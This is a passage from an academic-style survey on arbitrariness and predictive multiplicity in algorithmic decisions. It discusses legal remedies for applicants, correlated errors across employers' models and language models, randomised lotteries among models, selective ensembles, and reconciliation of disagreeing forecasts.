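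A model update can make advice to rejected applicants worthless. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (Ganesh, Daldaban and colleagues, 2024) describes a job candidate who learns that more experience would help. By the time she reapplies, the employer has updated its model, which now requires another college degree. Earlier research had shown that recourse can fail when the data change. Ganesh and colleagues argue that it can fail even when the data stay the same, because the new version may be a different one of many equally good models.

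Suppose the grant agency approves anyone whose predicted chance of finishing a course is at least 60%. In March it rejects Nadia, whose score is 52%, and tells her that a maths certificate would raise it to 61%. She spends £400 and three months getting one. In July the new model scores her at 58%, and the agency rejects her again.

Advice like this is fragile because it is based on the smallest change that works. It moved Nadia just above the threshold, where good models tend to disagree. Advice that took her to 70% might have been safer, but it would have required a bigger change from her.

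Her legal position depends on what the agency told her. The table applies the doctrines above, but no court has decided these cases.

| What Nadia can show | English law | US federal law |
|---|---|---|
| The old model would have approved her | no claim unless the switch was irrational | a claim if the switch changed a policy without a good explanation |
| The agency wrote that its current model would approve her with a certificate, and she got one | arguable, because the switch may have unfairly frustrated her reliance | stronger, because the agency should have considered people who followed its advice |
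| The agency wrote that she would get a grant if she got a certificate, and she did | strong, because the agency must show that breaking its promise is fair | the agency should have weighed her reliance, but such a promise would rarely bind it |

In English law, a promise must be "clear, unambiguous and devoid of relevant qualification". The agency could probably avoid making such a promise by adding that its criteria may change. That would protect the agency much more than it would protect Nadia, who would still have to decide whether to spend £400 on a certificate that might not help.

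In *Finucane*, Lord Kerr thought that people shouldn't have to prove they lost anything by trusting a promise, though he didn't need to decide the point. Nadia's expense would still help her, because the judgment quotes Lord Justice Laws, who said that breaking a promise is harder to justify if it was unambiguous, if the authority made it to an individual or a specific group, and if someone relied on it to their detriment. The agency's best reply would be that the new model makes better predictions. If the two models are equally accurate, the agency would have to rely on lower costs or easier maintenance, and it could achieve those aims while still honouring the few letters it had sent.

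An American court that agreed with Nadia would normally send the matter back to the agency instead of awarding her the grant. The agency could then consider her reliance, explain its decision properly and reject her again.

### The search for a less discriminatory model

Private employers and lenders don't owe the public these duties of explanation. But US employment law lets people challenge an employer's choice between equally accurate models if the choice affects groups differently. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, workers can challenge a practice that disproportionately excludes, for example, Black applicants, even if the employer didn't intend it. The employer can answer that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. The workers can still win by showing that another practice would meet the employer's needs with less disparity and that the employer refuses to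 adopt it. Congress wrote these steps into the statute in 1991, so this part of the law is settled.

That last step is more powerful because many good models exist. Suppose an employer's model shortlists 50% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants, and an equally accurate model would shortlist 45% and 40%. The employer can no longer claim to need the first model for accuracy.

Rejected applicants can rarely find the second model, however, because they have neither the training data nor the employer's software. Black, Koepke and colleagues argue in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) that companies should therefore have to look for such models themselves, in lending and housing as well as employment. No federal statute expressly requires this. Such a duty would need limits, since a company can always keep searching. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas conclude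 in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2025) that numbers alone can't define an acceptable alternative, and that the law would need a standard of reasonableness.

In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against unintentional disparities, known as disparate impact. The order could not repeal Title VII, so workers can still sue under it. Borrowers are in a weaker position because the credit discrimination statute doesn't mention disparate impact, and in November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau moved to remove it from its lending rules.

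An employer is on safer legal ground if it compares models before scoring any real applicants than if it replaces a model afterward because it dislikes the racial balance of the results. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against New Haven, which had thrown out a firefighters' promotion exam after seeing that white candidates did better. Even if an employer finds a fairer model, that model might also reject an applicant whom the original model rejected.

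### Whether unequal arbitrariness is discrimination

In the cases above, one group gets worse results than another. Ganesh and colleagues argue that an employer could break Canadian discrimination law even if every group does equally well on average, because decisions about one group depend more on which model the employer happened to choose.

In one hypothetical case, an Ontario employer chooses between two hiring models with the same overall performance and results by group. The models recommend the same majority candidates but different minority candidates. The employer knows this and picks one of the models, and a rejected minority candidate sues.

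Canadian courts would apply the test from *Moore v. British Columbia* (2012). The candidate must show that they have a protected characteristic, that they suffered an adverse impact, and that the characteristic was a factor in it. Ganesh and colleagues consider the adverse impact the hardest part to establish. They rely on the Supreme Court of Canada's definition of discrimination in *Andrews v. Law Society of British Columbia* (1989), which covers burdens that fall on one group and not on others. In their view, unpredictability is such a burden because minority candidates' outcomes depend more on luck, which makes it harder for them than for majority candidates to work out which jobs to apply for and how to improve their chances.

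Proving all three points would establish only a prima facie case, and the employer could then try to justify its standard. Under *Meiorin*, a 1999 Supreme Court decision, it would have to show that the standard was reasonably necessary for the job. This would be hard to show if the employer could easily have reduced the arbitrariness.

The argument is weakest in claiming that unpredictability harms the candidate. Each person sees one decision from one model, and candidates from the majority group can't see inside the model either. As with credit scores, variation between models may help someone who applies in several places. The claim is more convincing for someone like Nadia, who paid for advice that an update made useless, particularly if such losses fall mostly on one group.

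The argument also needs better evidence. Ganesh and colleagues trained small neural networks on 2,779 applications to Canadian companies and found that the models disagreed more about women than about men, but their legal example concerns an ethnic minority. Other studies have found racial gaps in some measures of disagreement and not in others, so a claimant would need evidence about the employer's own models. Ganesh and colleagues acknowledge that they have no real cases to draw on. The *Moore* test is settled law, but applying it to unequal arbitrariness is their proposal.

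### Reporting disagreement under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, including many used in hiring, education and access to essential services. The requirements cover private companies as well as public bodies, and they apply before anyone complains. Article 15 requires these systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. This seems to mean that accuracy must stay at an appropriate level over time. If so, a new version with the same accuracy could comply even if it reversed thousands of individual decisions.

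Frohnapfel and colleagues find a stronger basis for individual protection in the rules on documentation. Annex IV requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to tell regulators about "the degrees of accuracy for specific persons". Article 13 requires similar information for deployers, the organisations that use the systems, "when appropriate". Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that a model can't be reliable for a person if equally accurate models give conflicting predictions for her, so reporting these conflicts would be one way to comply.

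This reading is open to question because both provisions refer to specific persons "or groups of persons", and the paper's quotations leave out the reference to groups. A provider could reasonably argue that it complies by reporting accuracy separately for men and women, or for different age groups. Frohnapfel and colleagues also point out that a provider often can't know whom its customers will assess.

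Frohnapfel and colleagues therefore suggest that providers supply a tool that deployers can run on each new case to calculate a "conflict ratio", the share of good models that disagree with the majority. If 30 of 100 models reject an applicant and the rest approve her, the ratio is 0.3. Deployers would involve a person in decisions with high ratios, though Frohnapfel and colleagues accept that this goes beyond what the Act currently requires of deployers.

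The proposal is practical only if a provider needs just a modest number of models. To test this, Frohnapfel and colleagues compared sampling with full enumeration for simple decision trees. On a version of the COMPAS records, full enumeration produced over two million good trees, which gave conflicting predictions for 52% of people. A sample of only 500 trees, trained in the ordinary way, gave conflicting predictions for 48%.

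How much conflict a set of models reveals depends on how the models differ. In an artificial dataset, half of the cases had outcomes decided by a coin flip, so a good method should have found strong conflict in exactly those cases. Training 10,000 trees on the same data missed much of it, while training 200 trees, each on a different random resample of the data, came close to the right answer. This may help explain why Marx and colleagues' sample, which varied only the settings, missed so many conflicts, though the two studies also used different types of model.

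Small sets therefore look adequate for decision trees, but nobody can run this check on a large neural network. A conflict ratio of zero in a sample of models doesn't prove that all good models agree. The choice of margin also matters. In their tests on artificial data and American employment records, Frohnapfel and colleagues counted a model as good if its accuracy was within 10 percentage points of the best. The best model on the employment records was about 78% accurate, so models at 68% also qualified. An applicant whom only those weaker models would approve has little reason to complain.

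European standards bodies are still working out how providers should measure performance, and a provider that follows the official standards is presumed to comply with the Act. Those standards will probably determine whether individual reporting becomes a real obligation. Most of the high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026 or 2027, but the EU reopened that timetable with a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus.

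## When every decision-maker makes the same mistake

Someone turned down by one lender can normally try another, but this helps only if the next lender might decide differently. Many organisations buy their software from the same few vendors. In 2023, more than 60 of the 100 largest US companies used HireVue's hiring algorithms. If a shared model wrongly rejects an applicant, applying it consistently means that every organisation using it will reject her.

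### Creel and Hellman on scale

Creel and Hellman hold that a single arbitrary refusal generally wrongs nobody, but they think widespread use of the same arbitrary rule can wrong people. They imagine training data in which the few graduates of one college were all, by coincidence, bad employees. A model might learn from this data to reject that college's graduates. A good candidate from the college loses one chance if a single employer uses the model, but she may not find work in her field at all if most employers use it.

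They argue that shutting someone out of most jobs or loans harms them seriously enough to need a justification. A rule that helps employers find good workers has some justification, though perhaps not enough if the exclusion is severe, while an arbitrary rule has none. The wrong is therefore the systematic exclusion, and arbitrariness matters only because it leaves that exclusion unjustified. How serious the wrong is depends on how many decision-makers use the rule and how much people need the jobs or loans they are denied.

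Creel and Hellman want governments to stop one company's algorithms from dominating a sector, but doubt this would be enough. Competing firms often train on the same data and can pick up the same accidental patterns. Ganesh and colleagues add that developers who follow the same conventions tend to produce models that behave alike. The result is outcome homogenization, in which many decision-makers reject the same individuals because their models make the same mistakes.

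### Ten employers with the same error rate

Suppose a qualified applicant applies to ten employers, each of which wrongly rejects 10% of qualified people. The chance that all ten reject her is one in ten billion (0.1¹⁰) if their errors are independent, but 10% if they all use the same model.

| For a qualified applicant | Independent errors | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of wrongful rejections | 1 | 1 |
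| Chance of no wrongful rejection | 35% | 90% |
| Chance that all ten reject her | 1 in 10 billion | 10% |

The employers make the same number of mistakes whether they share a model or use different ones, and with a shared model most applicants are never wrongly rejected. But an applicant wrongly rejected under the shared model is turned down by all ten employers, which could end her career, whereas a rejection from only one of them would do her very little harm.

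The errors don't have to be identical for this to happen. If half of each employer's mistakes fall on the same people, all ten employers reject the same 5% or so of qualified applicants. That is half the rate for a shared model and 500 million times the rate for independent errors.

Disagreement between models can protect people. Singh and Castillo found that their 78 scoring rules mostly made the same mistakes, which is reassuring for a prison service that has to pick one. But if 78 employers each used a different one of those rules, an applicant misjudged by one employer would usually be misjudged by the others too.

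### What happened to real applicants

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied about 4 million applications to 156 employers that used the same vendor, pymetrics. Applicants played online games that measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each position, a model compared an applicant's play with that of current employees and either recommended the applicant or didn't. The vendor reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so someone who played badly once carried the result from one employer to the next. Forty-two of the models also served more than one company.

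On average, the models didn't recommend 41.8% of applications, and usually no human looked at those applications. If the models had rejected each application independently at that rate, about 3% of people who applied to four positions would have got no recommendation, but the actual share was 10%. Among people who applied to ten positions, the share would have been about 0.02%, but it was 4%. Bommasani and colleagues made this comparison more carefully, using each position's own rejection rate, and also found more people with no recommendation than chance would produce.

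They then ran 939 applicants through 495 of the vendor's models. Every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them, but applicants can't apply everywhere. When the simulation limited them to positions connected to ones they had really applied for, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk that all would be rejected below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models had been independent.

The study can't show how many of these rejections were mistakes, because it has no separate measure of how good the applicants were. Ten unrelated recruiters would also tend to reject the same weak candidate. Bommasani and colleagues point to an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. Total rejections in that experiment were about as common as expected by chance. However, the researchers designed the applications to be equally appealing,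 which removes most of the differences in quality that would make independent employers agree. The comparison therefore probably overstates how much of the pattern is due to the shared vendor.

### How alike language models' mistakes are

Employers that use language models from different companies might expect more variety. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this on more than 350 models. They measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong, since two accurate models will often agree by being right.

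On one set of questions with four options each, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. They would have matched a third of the time if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On another set, where most questions had ten options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Some matching above chance is to be expected because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and Kim and colleagues accept that their measure ignores this. Still, an applicant misjudged by two models is no better off if they made the same tempting mistake than if they matched by coincidence.

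Models made more similar mistakes if they came from the same company, had the same underlying design or were of similar size. In the larger collection of models, sharing a company raised the match rate by about 7 percentage points and sharing a design by about 8. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even after accounting for these factors. They misjudge fewer people, but someone misjudged by one of them is less likely to find another that judges her correctly. Shared mistakes also make models less reliable at checking each other. When Kim and colleagues had models grade other models' answers, the graders marked wrong answers as correct if they would have given the same answers themselves.

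For hiring, they had 20 language models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, then simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If 20 firms picked interviewees at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview (0.75²⁰). When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If every firm used the same model, the figure would be 75%, because all of them would interview the same quarter. Using different models therefore left far fewer applicants without an interview than using a single model, but far more than random selection would. Some of the 20% were presumably unsuited to the job.

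Newer models show the same tendency. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) gave ten of them pairs of invented candidates and asked which to call back. They tested each model before and after post-training, the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions. They counted a candidate as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models usually preferred the rival. Post-training raised the share excluded from 5.6% to 17.3%. If the models' preferences were independent and evenly split, the share would be about 1%.

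Most of the increase seems to have happened because post-trained models gave more weight to qualifications and so agreed more about who was better. But post-training also increased the bias against older applicants in eight of the ten models. Afterwards, the models excluded 20.1% of candidates whose graduation dates put them over 45, and 14.5% of those under 35. The candidates' other details were the same, so qualifications can't explain this gap. An employer that audited only its own model would find a modest age bias but wouldn't learn that its competitors' models shared it.

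### The reply that someone has to lose

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that sharing an algorithm needn't shut more people out. Suppose two firms have one job each, and three people apply to both. With a shared ranking, the first firm hires the top candidate, the second hires the runner-up whom the first turned down, and one person is left without work. With different rankings, one person is still left without work, though it may be someone else.

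The ten-employer calculation doesn't produce this result because it assumes that every employer accepts everyone its model approves. That assumption is reasonable for an early screening round, or for lenders with plenty of money. It doesn't hold in a market with a fixed number of vacancies, and Hedden and Raghavan are right about the numbers in such a market.

In simulations, Kim and colleagues even found that a shared model had some advantages for applicants. With 60 applicants and 30 jobs, those who were hired got jobs at firms they liked better, because a candidate whom one firm wanted had offers from the others too. People who could send out many applications also gained less from doing so. With a shared model, someone who sent 30 applications was about twice as likely to find a job as someone who sent one, compared with seven times as likely when firms chose at random.

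But Creel and Hellman object to who loses and why, as well as to how many people lose. If the shared rule is arbitrary, it may leave the same person out of work year after year. Hedden and Raghavan answer that any decent algorithm responds to things that change, such as new qualifications and recent performance, so different people will be at the bottom each year. They add that a mixture of algorithms can also keep rejecting the same person. This is a good defence of shared algorithms that work well, but it doesn't help the graduate whose college counts against her, because she can't change where she studied.

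Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously the worry that a shared algorithm stops people from learning. If the first few recruiters skip a good candidate's profile on a hiring platform, the platform may show it to fewer recruiters, and nobody finds out that she is good. Recruiters working from separate information would be more likely to give her a try. In Hedden and Raghavan's simulations, firms with independent estimates of candidates also hired better people overall than firms sharing one equally accurate estimate. Employers therefore have reasons to want some variety, although each may still prefer the shared tool if it is slightly better than what the employer could build alone.

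### Using chance on purpose

Creel and Hellman's remedy is to keep several good models and pick one at random for each decision. In their example, ten of 1,000 applicants are qualified. One model's only mistake is rejecting Juan, and another's is rejecting Alice. If ten employers all use the first model, all ten reject Juan. If each employer instead tosses a coin to choose between the two models, the chance that all ten reject him is 1 in 1,024, and no employer loses any accuracy.

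The employers have to draw separately. If a vendor tosses one coin and sends the result to all ten, all ten will still reject either Juan or Alice. Drawing among models also doesn't help a person whom every model rejects, and language models may all reject many of the same people.

*Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) proposes lotteries among people instead. It builds on the philosopher John Broome's idea that people can have claims to a scarce good because they need or deserve it, and that stronger claims shouldn't completely override weaker ones. Suppose two patients need the same kidney, and one has a 51% chance of surviving with it and the other 49%. Always choosing the first gives the second no chance at the kidney, even though their claim is almost as strong. Broome would hold a lottery that gives each patient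 a chance proportional to the strength of their claim.

The philosopher Brad Hooker objected that such a lottery could produce a terrible result when claims are very unequal. In Jain and colleagues' version of the case, a patient with a 1% chance of surviving might win the kidney over one with a 99% chance. The researchers therefore suggest limiting the lottery to people near the cut-off. With 250 places for 1,000 people, the top 125 would get places outright, and the next 250 would enter a weighted draw for the remaining 125.

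They tried this on Swiss records of unemployed people, counting a place on a support programme as well used if it went to someone who would otherwise have been out of work for at least a year. They also tried a second kind of lottery, in which they retrained each model on 11 random samples of the data, gave places to everyone that all 11 versions ranked high enough, and held a draw for the remaining places. A person's chance in the draw depended on how many versions had ranked her high enough.

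| Type of model | Places given by lottery | Well-used places, no lottery | Lottery near the cut-off | Lottery where versions disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 14% | 63.1% | 62.8% | 62.9% |
| Random forest | 32% | 64.3% | 63.7% | 64.1% |
| Decision tree | 74% | 62.9% | 58.9% | 61.5% |

The lotteries gave up very little benefit with the first two types of model, but more with decision trees, whose versions disagreed so much that most places went into the draw. The lottery based on disagreement gave up less in every case, which makes sense because it leaves to chance only the choices that already depended on chance in training. In separate simulations with more than two decision-makers, a lottery that gave up 2% of the expected benefit cut the rate of total rejection by more than 20%.

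Some research funders, including the British Academy and the Volkswagen Foundation, already draw at random from proposals above a minimum standard, according to *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025). The paper objects that a weak proposal can then win while a clearly better one loses. Limiting the draw to a middle band of proposals reduces this problem, but chances then change abruptly at the band's edges. In an example from *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026), a higher score brings one more proposal into the draw, which cuts the chances of two others from a half to a third. The paper's solution is to make each proposal's chance rise gradually with its score.

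### Objections to lotteries

Hedden and Raghavan doubt that fairness calls for a lottery when candidates are unequal, since fairness may require hiring the best one. They add that even if the ideal were a 90% chance for one candidate and 10% for the other, hiring the first outright would be closer to that than tossing a coin. This is a strong objection to an even draw among candidates who clearly differ, but it has little force near the cut-off, where the scores are too uncertain to show who is better.

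Lotteries also make decisions harder to explain. Meyer and colleagues note that US credit law requires lenders to justify refusals. Creel and Hellman prefer drawing among models partly because each decision then still has a reason, the one used by the chosen model. But if another model in the draw would have approved the applicant, that reason is only part of the explanation, and an honest lender would also tell her about the draw. The lender could tell her how to improve her chances next time, but not how to guarantee approval.

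Meyer and colleagues found in their survey that the public dislikes random decisions. But participants judged one system at a time, so the survey doesn't show what people would think of a lottery meant to stop every employer from rejecting the same person. People generally accept lotteries for dividing up scarce goods, and employers and funders could explain that they are using lotteries for this purpose. Jain and colleagues would not extend lotteries to criminal justice, where courts have to decide each defendant's case on its own facts and acquittals aren't a scarce good.

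### Consistency within institutions and variety between them

Society can treat like cases alike and still give people a second chance, because formal justice applies within an institution and the second chance comes from a different one. Ten employers can each treat identical files identically while using ten different models. The two goals conflict when all ten use the same model, because each employer still treats like cases alike, but the variety between employers that gave applicants a second chance is gone.

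| Arrangement | Identical files at one employer | An applicant whom some good models reject |
|---|---|---|
| Each employer has its own fixed model | same answer | can succeed elsewhere |
| All employers share one fixed model | same answer | may lose everywhere |
| Each employer draws a new model for every applicant | answers can differ | can succeed elsewhere |
| Each employer draws one model and keeps it | same answer | can succeed elsewhere |

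Creel and Hellman propose the third arrangement, which gives up some consistency within each employer. The fourth keeps that consistency. Each of the ten employers tosses a coin once and keeps the model it gets, so two people with identical files get the same answer from any one employer. The chance that all ten reject Juan is still 1 in 1,024. A vendor could do this by assigning its good models to clients at random.

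The fourth arrangement works only if the models make different mistakes, and they may not if a vendor trains them all on the same data. Bone and colleagues suggest that firms put together their own post-training data instead of relying on the same public datasets. The arrangement also doesn't help where a single institution makes every decision, as with most state benefits. There, a second chance has to come from an appeal to someone who doesn't rely on the same model.

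## Settling disagreements between equally accurate models

When a lender's equally accurate models disagree about an applicant, the lender still has to give an answer. It could decide by lottery or use the model that treats groups most equally, but neither makes the models agree. Other methods combine the models' answers, correct the models, or pass the case to a person.

### Letting many models vote

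An ensemble is a group of models that together produce one answer. A lender might train eleven models that differ only in their random seeds, then either take a majority vote or average their scores. The two methods can give different results. If the threshold for approval is 60% and three models score an applicant at 59%, 59% and 90%, the lender would reject her by majority vote but approve her by average score, which is 69%.

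How much a vote helps depends on how divided the models are. Suppose a share $p$ of the models that a training process could produce would approve an applicant. The chance that a majority of $n$ models approves her, where $n$ is odd, is:

$$q_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

A second ensemble trained in the same way would give her the opposite answer to the first with probability $2q_n(1-q_n)$.

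| Share of models that approve her | One model | 11 models | 101 models | 1,001 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18% | 0.06% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 70% | 42% | 14% | under 0.01% | almost 0 |
| 55% | 50% | 46% | 26% | 0.1% |
| 51% | 50% | 50% | 49% | 39% |

Eleven models are enough to give the first applicant a stable result, but even a thousand do little to stabilize the last applicant's. Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) point out in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* that for an ensemble of any fixed size, some people's results would flip if a few of its models were different.

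Voting also makes a mistake more likely when most models share it. If 90% of the possible models wrongly reject someone, a majority vote of eleven randomly chosen models raises her chance of rejection from 90% to 99.97%.

Combining models does not always give the most accurate result. Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, built pools of 25 good models of several types on four datasets. Averaging the models' scores was 1–4% more accurate than picking a model at random for each person. But on three of the datasets, the single model that had done best on held-back records was more accurate than averaging, by up to 2.6%.

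The lender has to train and run every model in the ensemble, and may find its decisions harder to explain. Black and colleagues compared similarly accurate neural networks trained on German credit records and found that, on average, two networks shared fewer than two of their five most influential features. Ensembles roughly doubled the agreement on key measures, but two ensembles can still reach the same decision based on different features.

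### Declining to decide

Some people remain close to an even split however many models vote. Black and colleagues' solution is a "selective ensemble", which abstains when the vote is too close:

1. Train several models with different seeds and count their answers.
2. Calculate how often a fair coin would produce a split at least this uneven.
3. If that probability is no higher than a chosen limit, $\alpha$, give the majority's answer. Otherwise, abstain.

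With $\alpha$ at 5%, ten models have to split at least 9–1, twenty at least 15–5, and a hundred at least 61–39.

For any given person, the method has at most an $\alpha$ chance of giving an answer that most models from the same training process would not give. Two such ensembles therefore contradict each other about that person with probability at most $2\alpha$. If cases where one answers and the other abstains also count as disagreements, the average disagreement rate is at most $2(\alpha+\beta)$, where $\beta$ is an upper limit on the abstention rate. This bound is 20% when $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 5%, but Black and colleagues found much less disagreement in practice. On seven datasets, ensembles of ten models never contradicted each other, and they usually abstained in 1–5% of cases.

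If exactly half of the possible models would approve an applicant, two selective ensembles of ten models would contradict each other about her only about once in 4,300 tries, but each ensemble would abstain 98% of the time. An applicant whom 70% of models would approve would also often have to wait for a decision, because an ensemble of ten would abstain on her 85% of the time. An ensemble of a hundred would abstain only 2% of the time, so the lender can make such waits less common by paying for more models.

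Lockfisch and colleagues used a simpler rule on medical images, answering only when all the models agreed. Adding models makes abstention more common. If 90% of possible models would approve an applicant, ten models chosen at random will all approve the applicant about 35% of the time, and a hundred almost never will. The rule also fails to catch mistakes that every model makes.

Cooper has also combined ensembles with abstention, using self-consistency to decide when to abstain. This would leave many cases undecided where models disagree a lot. If a court used the random forests that Cooper and colleagues trained on COMPAS records and abstained below a self-consistency of 0.7, it would have to decide about half its cases some other way.

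Most of the harm from abstention falls on the person waiting for a decision. A borrower who needs money this week may lose a flat while her file sits in a queue, and a lender with too few reviewers might let such applications lapse. People with unusual files will be delayed more often, because models disagree more about them. A benefits agency could reduce the harm by paying claimants provisionally until someone reviews their cases. Lenders will be more reluctant to lend provisionally, since they can't easily get the money back. Both should track who waits and for how long, because the abstention rate could be low overall but high for a small group.

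### Using a disagreement to find a mistake

Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, use disagreements to improve the models, whereas voting and abstention leave the models unchanged. If one model gives a large group of borrowers a 75% chance of repaying and another gives the same people 45%, at least one of them must be wrong about the group's average. The lender can find out which by checking what share of the group repaid.

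The Reconcile procedure takes two models and a set of records that neither was trained on. The user chooses $g$, how far apart the models' scores for a person must be to count as a disagreement, and $s$, the share of people on whom the models may still disagree.

1. Find everyone whose two scores differ by more than $g$. Separate the people to whom the first model gives the higher score from those to whom the second does.
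2. In each group, compare each model's average score with the share of people who actually repaid.
3. Pick the model and group with the worst error, taking account of the group's size, and shift that model's scores for the group by the average error.
4. Repeat until the models disagree about less than a share $s$ of people.

The second step always finds an error. Within a group, one model's scores are all more than $g$ above the other's, so the two averages are more than $g$ apart and at least one is off by $g/2$ or more. Shifting the scores of a group that makes up a share $\mu$ of people by $\Delta$ lowers the model's average squared error by $\mu\Delta^2$. That error can't fall below zero, so the process has to end. If $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the models' initial squared errors, the number of corrections is at most:

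$$T \le \frac{16\,(B_1+B_2)}{s\,g^2}$$

Suppose a lender has 1,000 fresh records and two models, A and B, which are scoring versions of Rule A and Rule B. In these records, 200 people have a job but no savings, 200 have savings but no job, and half of each group repaid. Model A gives the first group a 75% chance of repaying and the second 45%, while Model B does the reverse. With $g$ at 20 points, the procedure lowers Model A's scores for the first group and Model B's scores for the second by 25 points, to 50%. Both models now give all 400 people either 45% or 50%, so with a threshold of 60% they both reject all of them.

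The models now agree on the applicants' chances of repaying, and both are more accurate. But a lender that can afford only 200 loans for these 400 people still has to choose who gets one, and reconciliation can't break ties between people whose chances are the same.

Roth and colleagues conclude that two equally accurate models can't disagree substantially unless at least one of them can be improved. This is compatible with the substantial disagreements found in Rashomon sets, because those sets usually contain only one family of formulas, such as linear classifiers. A corrected model consists of the original formula plus a list of adjustments, so it can fall outside the family. The lender has to keep running both models to apply the adjustments, and would struggle to explain the adjustments to an applicant.

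They also stress that the procedure guarantees that the models will agree, but not that they will be right. Suppose it rains on half of all days. Perhaps every day had a 50% chance of rain, or perhaps the rainy days were chosen at random in advance, so that each day's chance was either 0% or 100%. We can't tell which from a record of the wet days. Two forecasters who both say 50% have no disagreement to settle, but a third with better information could prove them both wrong.

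The need for fresh records is a serious obstacle in lending. Roth and colleagues consider the amount of data needed remarkably small because it doesn't grow with the complexity of the models, but it grows quickly as $s$ shrinks. Ignoring constants and slower-growing terms, getting models to agree about 95% of people takes about 400 times as many records as estimating one average for a group containing 5% of them. The records must also cover the people the models disagree about. A lender that has always used Rule A has no repayment records for people with savings and no job.

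Some people will still get conflicting scores. Roth and colleagues imagine one of them, Kasey, who gains nothing from hearing that the models agree on 99% of other people. Because there are few people like him, they argue, it is practical for an institution to send their cases to a panel of experts or give them the most favourable score. Far fewer people would then get the benefit of the doubt than when Sokol and colleagues applied it to everyone on whom good models disagreed.

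Roth and colleagues also describe a "contestable model", which outsiders can challenge by identifying a group whose scores are wrong on average. A single set of records can be used for a very large number of challenges. But the model's owner can dismiss a challenge if the group is too small, so the system would help a single borrower less than an organisation acting for many.

### How well reconciliation works

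In *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025), Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues ran the procedure 4,517 times on pairs of models from five datasets, including COMPAS and German credit records. The two models in each pair initially differed by more than 20 points on at least 5% of people. The procedure never needed more than seven rounds, although the formula allowed an average of about 2,800. Disagreement on separate test records nearly always fell to zero.

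The models in each pair were only roughly equal in accuracy at the start. Their squared errors could differ by up to 0.05, which is large compared with the errors of about 0.15 that the final models had on one income dataset. Some disagreements were probably easy to resolve because one model was clearly worse.

To combine more than two models, Behzad and colleagues reconcile a pair, keep one of the results, reconcile it with a third model, and so on. The outcome depends on the order. On the income data, one order gave a final error of 0.155 and another gave 0.146. On COMPAS, the remaining ambiguity could differ by more than 10 percentage points between orders. Picking the order at random therefore brings back some of the arbitrariness the method was meant to remove.

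They also prove that if one model is accurate for a minority group, reconciliation will pass much of that accuracy on to the other models. But the proof applies only to groups whose share of the population is larger than $\sqrt{4g+3s}$. Their experiments set $g$ to 0.2 and $s$ to 0.05, which puts the threshold at 97%, so the result covers no minority group. Even with both values at 0.01, it would cover only groups that make up at least 26% of the population.

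Haghighat and colleagues developed a version for whole pools of models. It repeatedly picks the pairs that disagree most, finds which model in each pair does worse where they disagree, and moves that model's scores towards a mixture of the actual outcomes and the pool's original average. It keeps a change only if the model's error falls. They also tried adding two other methods. Local patching shifts a model's score for an applicant if the model's scores were mostly too high or mostly too low for the people most similar to her. Outlier correction changes recorded outcomes that are very unlikely according to the pool's predictions.

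The table compares the results with simple averaging. Two models "disagree" here if their scores for a person differ by more than 5 points.

| Dataset | Disagreement, reconciliation only | Accuracy, reconciliation only | Disagreement, all three methods | Accuracy, all three methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | −99.7% | +0.3% | −98.8% | +0.3% |
| COMPAS | −99.8% | −0.7% | −99.0% | −0.7% |
| Moving house | −90.5% | +1.0% | −87.7% | +0.9% |
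| Commuting time | −96.1% | +2.6% | −95.6% | +2.4% |

Reconciliation removed nearly all the disagreement with little or no loss of accuracy. Part of this reduction is built into the method, because moving models towards their shared average makes them agree whether or not the average is right. Haghighat and colleagues accept that reconciliation doesn't fix mistakes the models share, so they added local patching. Used alone, patching lowered accuracy on all four datasets, by up to 4.2%, possibly because it relied on only five similar people.

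Outlier correction is the hardest of the three to defend. In the loan example, 2 of the 30 people with both a job and savings defaulted. Those defaults may be accurate records of a 7% risk. If the lender changed them to repayments, its models would agree more often, but they would learn that such people never default.

### Choosing which cases a person should check

A lender with only a few reviewers has to decide which cases they should see. Counting the models' votes can mislead the lender. If ten models all score an applicant at 52% and the threshold is 50%, the vote is unanimous even though every score is barely above the threshold.

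*Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* proposes a check that uses the scores themselves. It starts with the distance between the ensemble's average score and 50%. It then makes many slightly altered copies of the applicant's file and measures how much each model's score changes. For $M$ models $f_k$ and $S$ altered copies $v_j$ of a file $x$, the consistency score is:

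$$c(x) = \left|\bar f(x) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right| - \frac{1}{MS}\sum_{k=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{S}\left|f_k(x)-f_k(v_j)\right|$$

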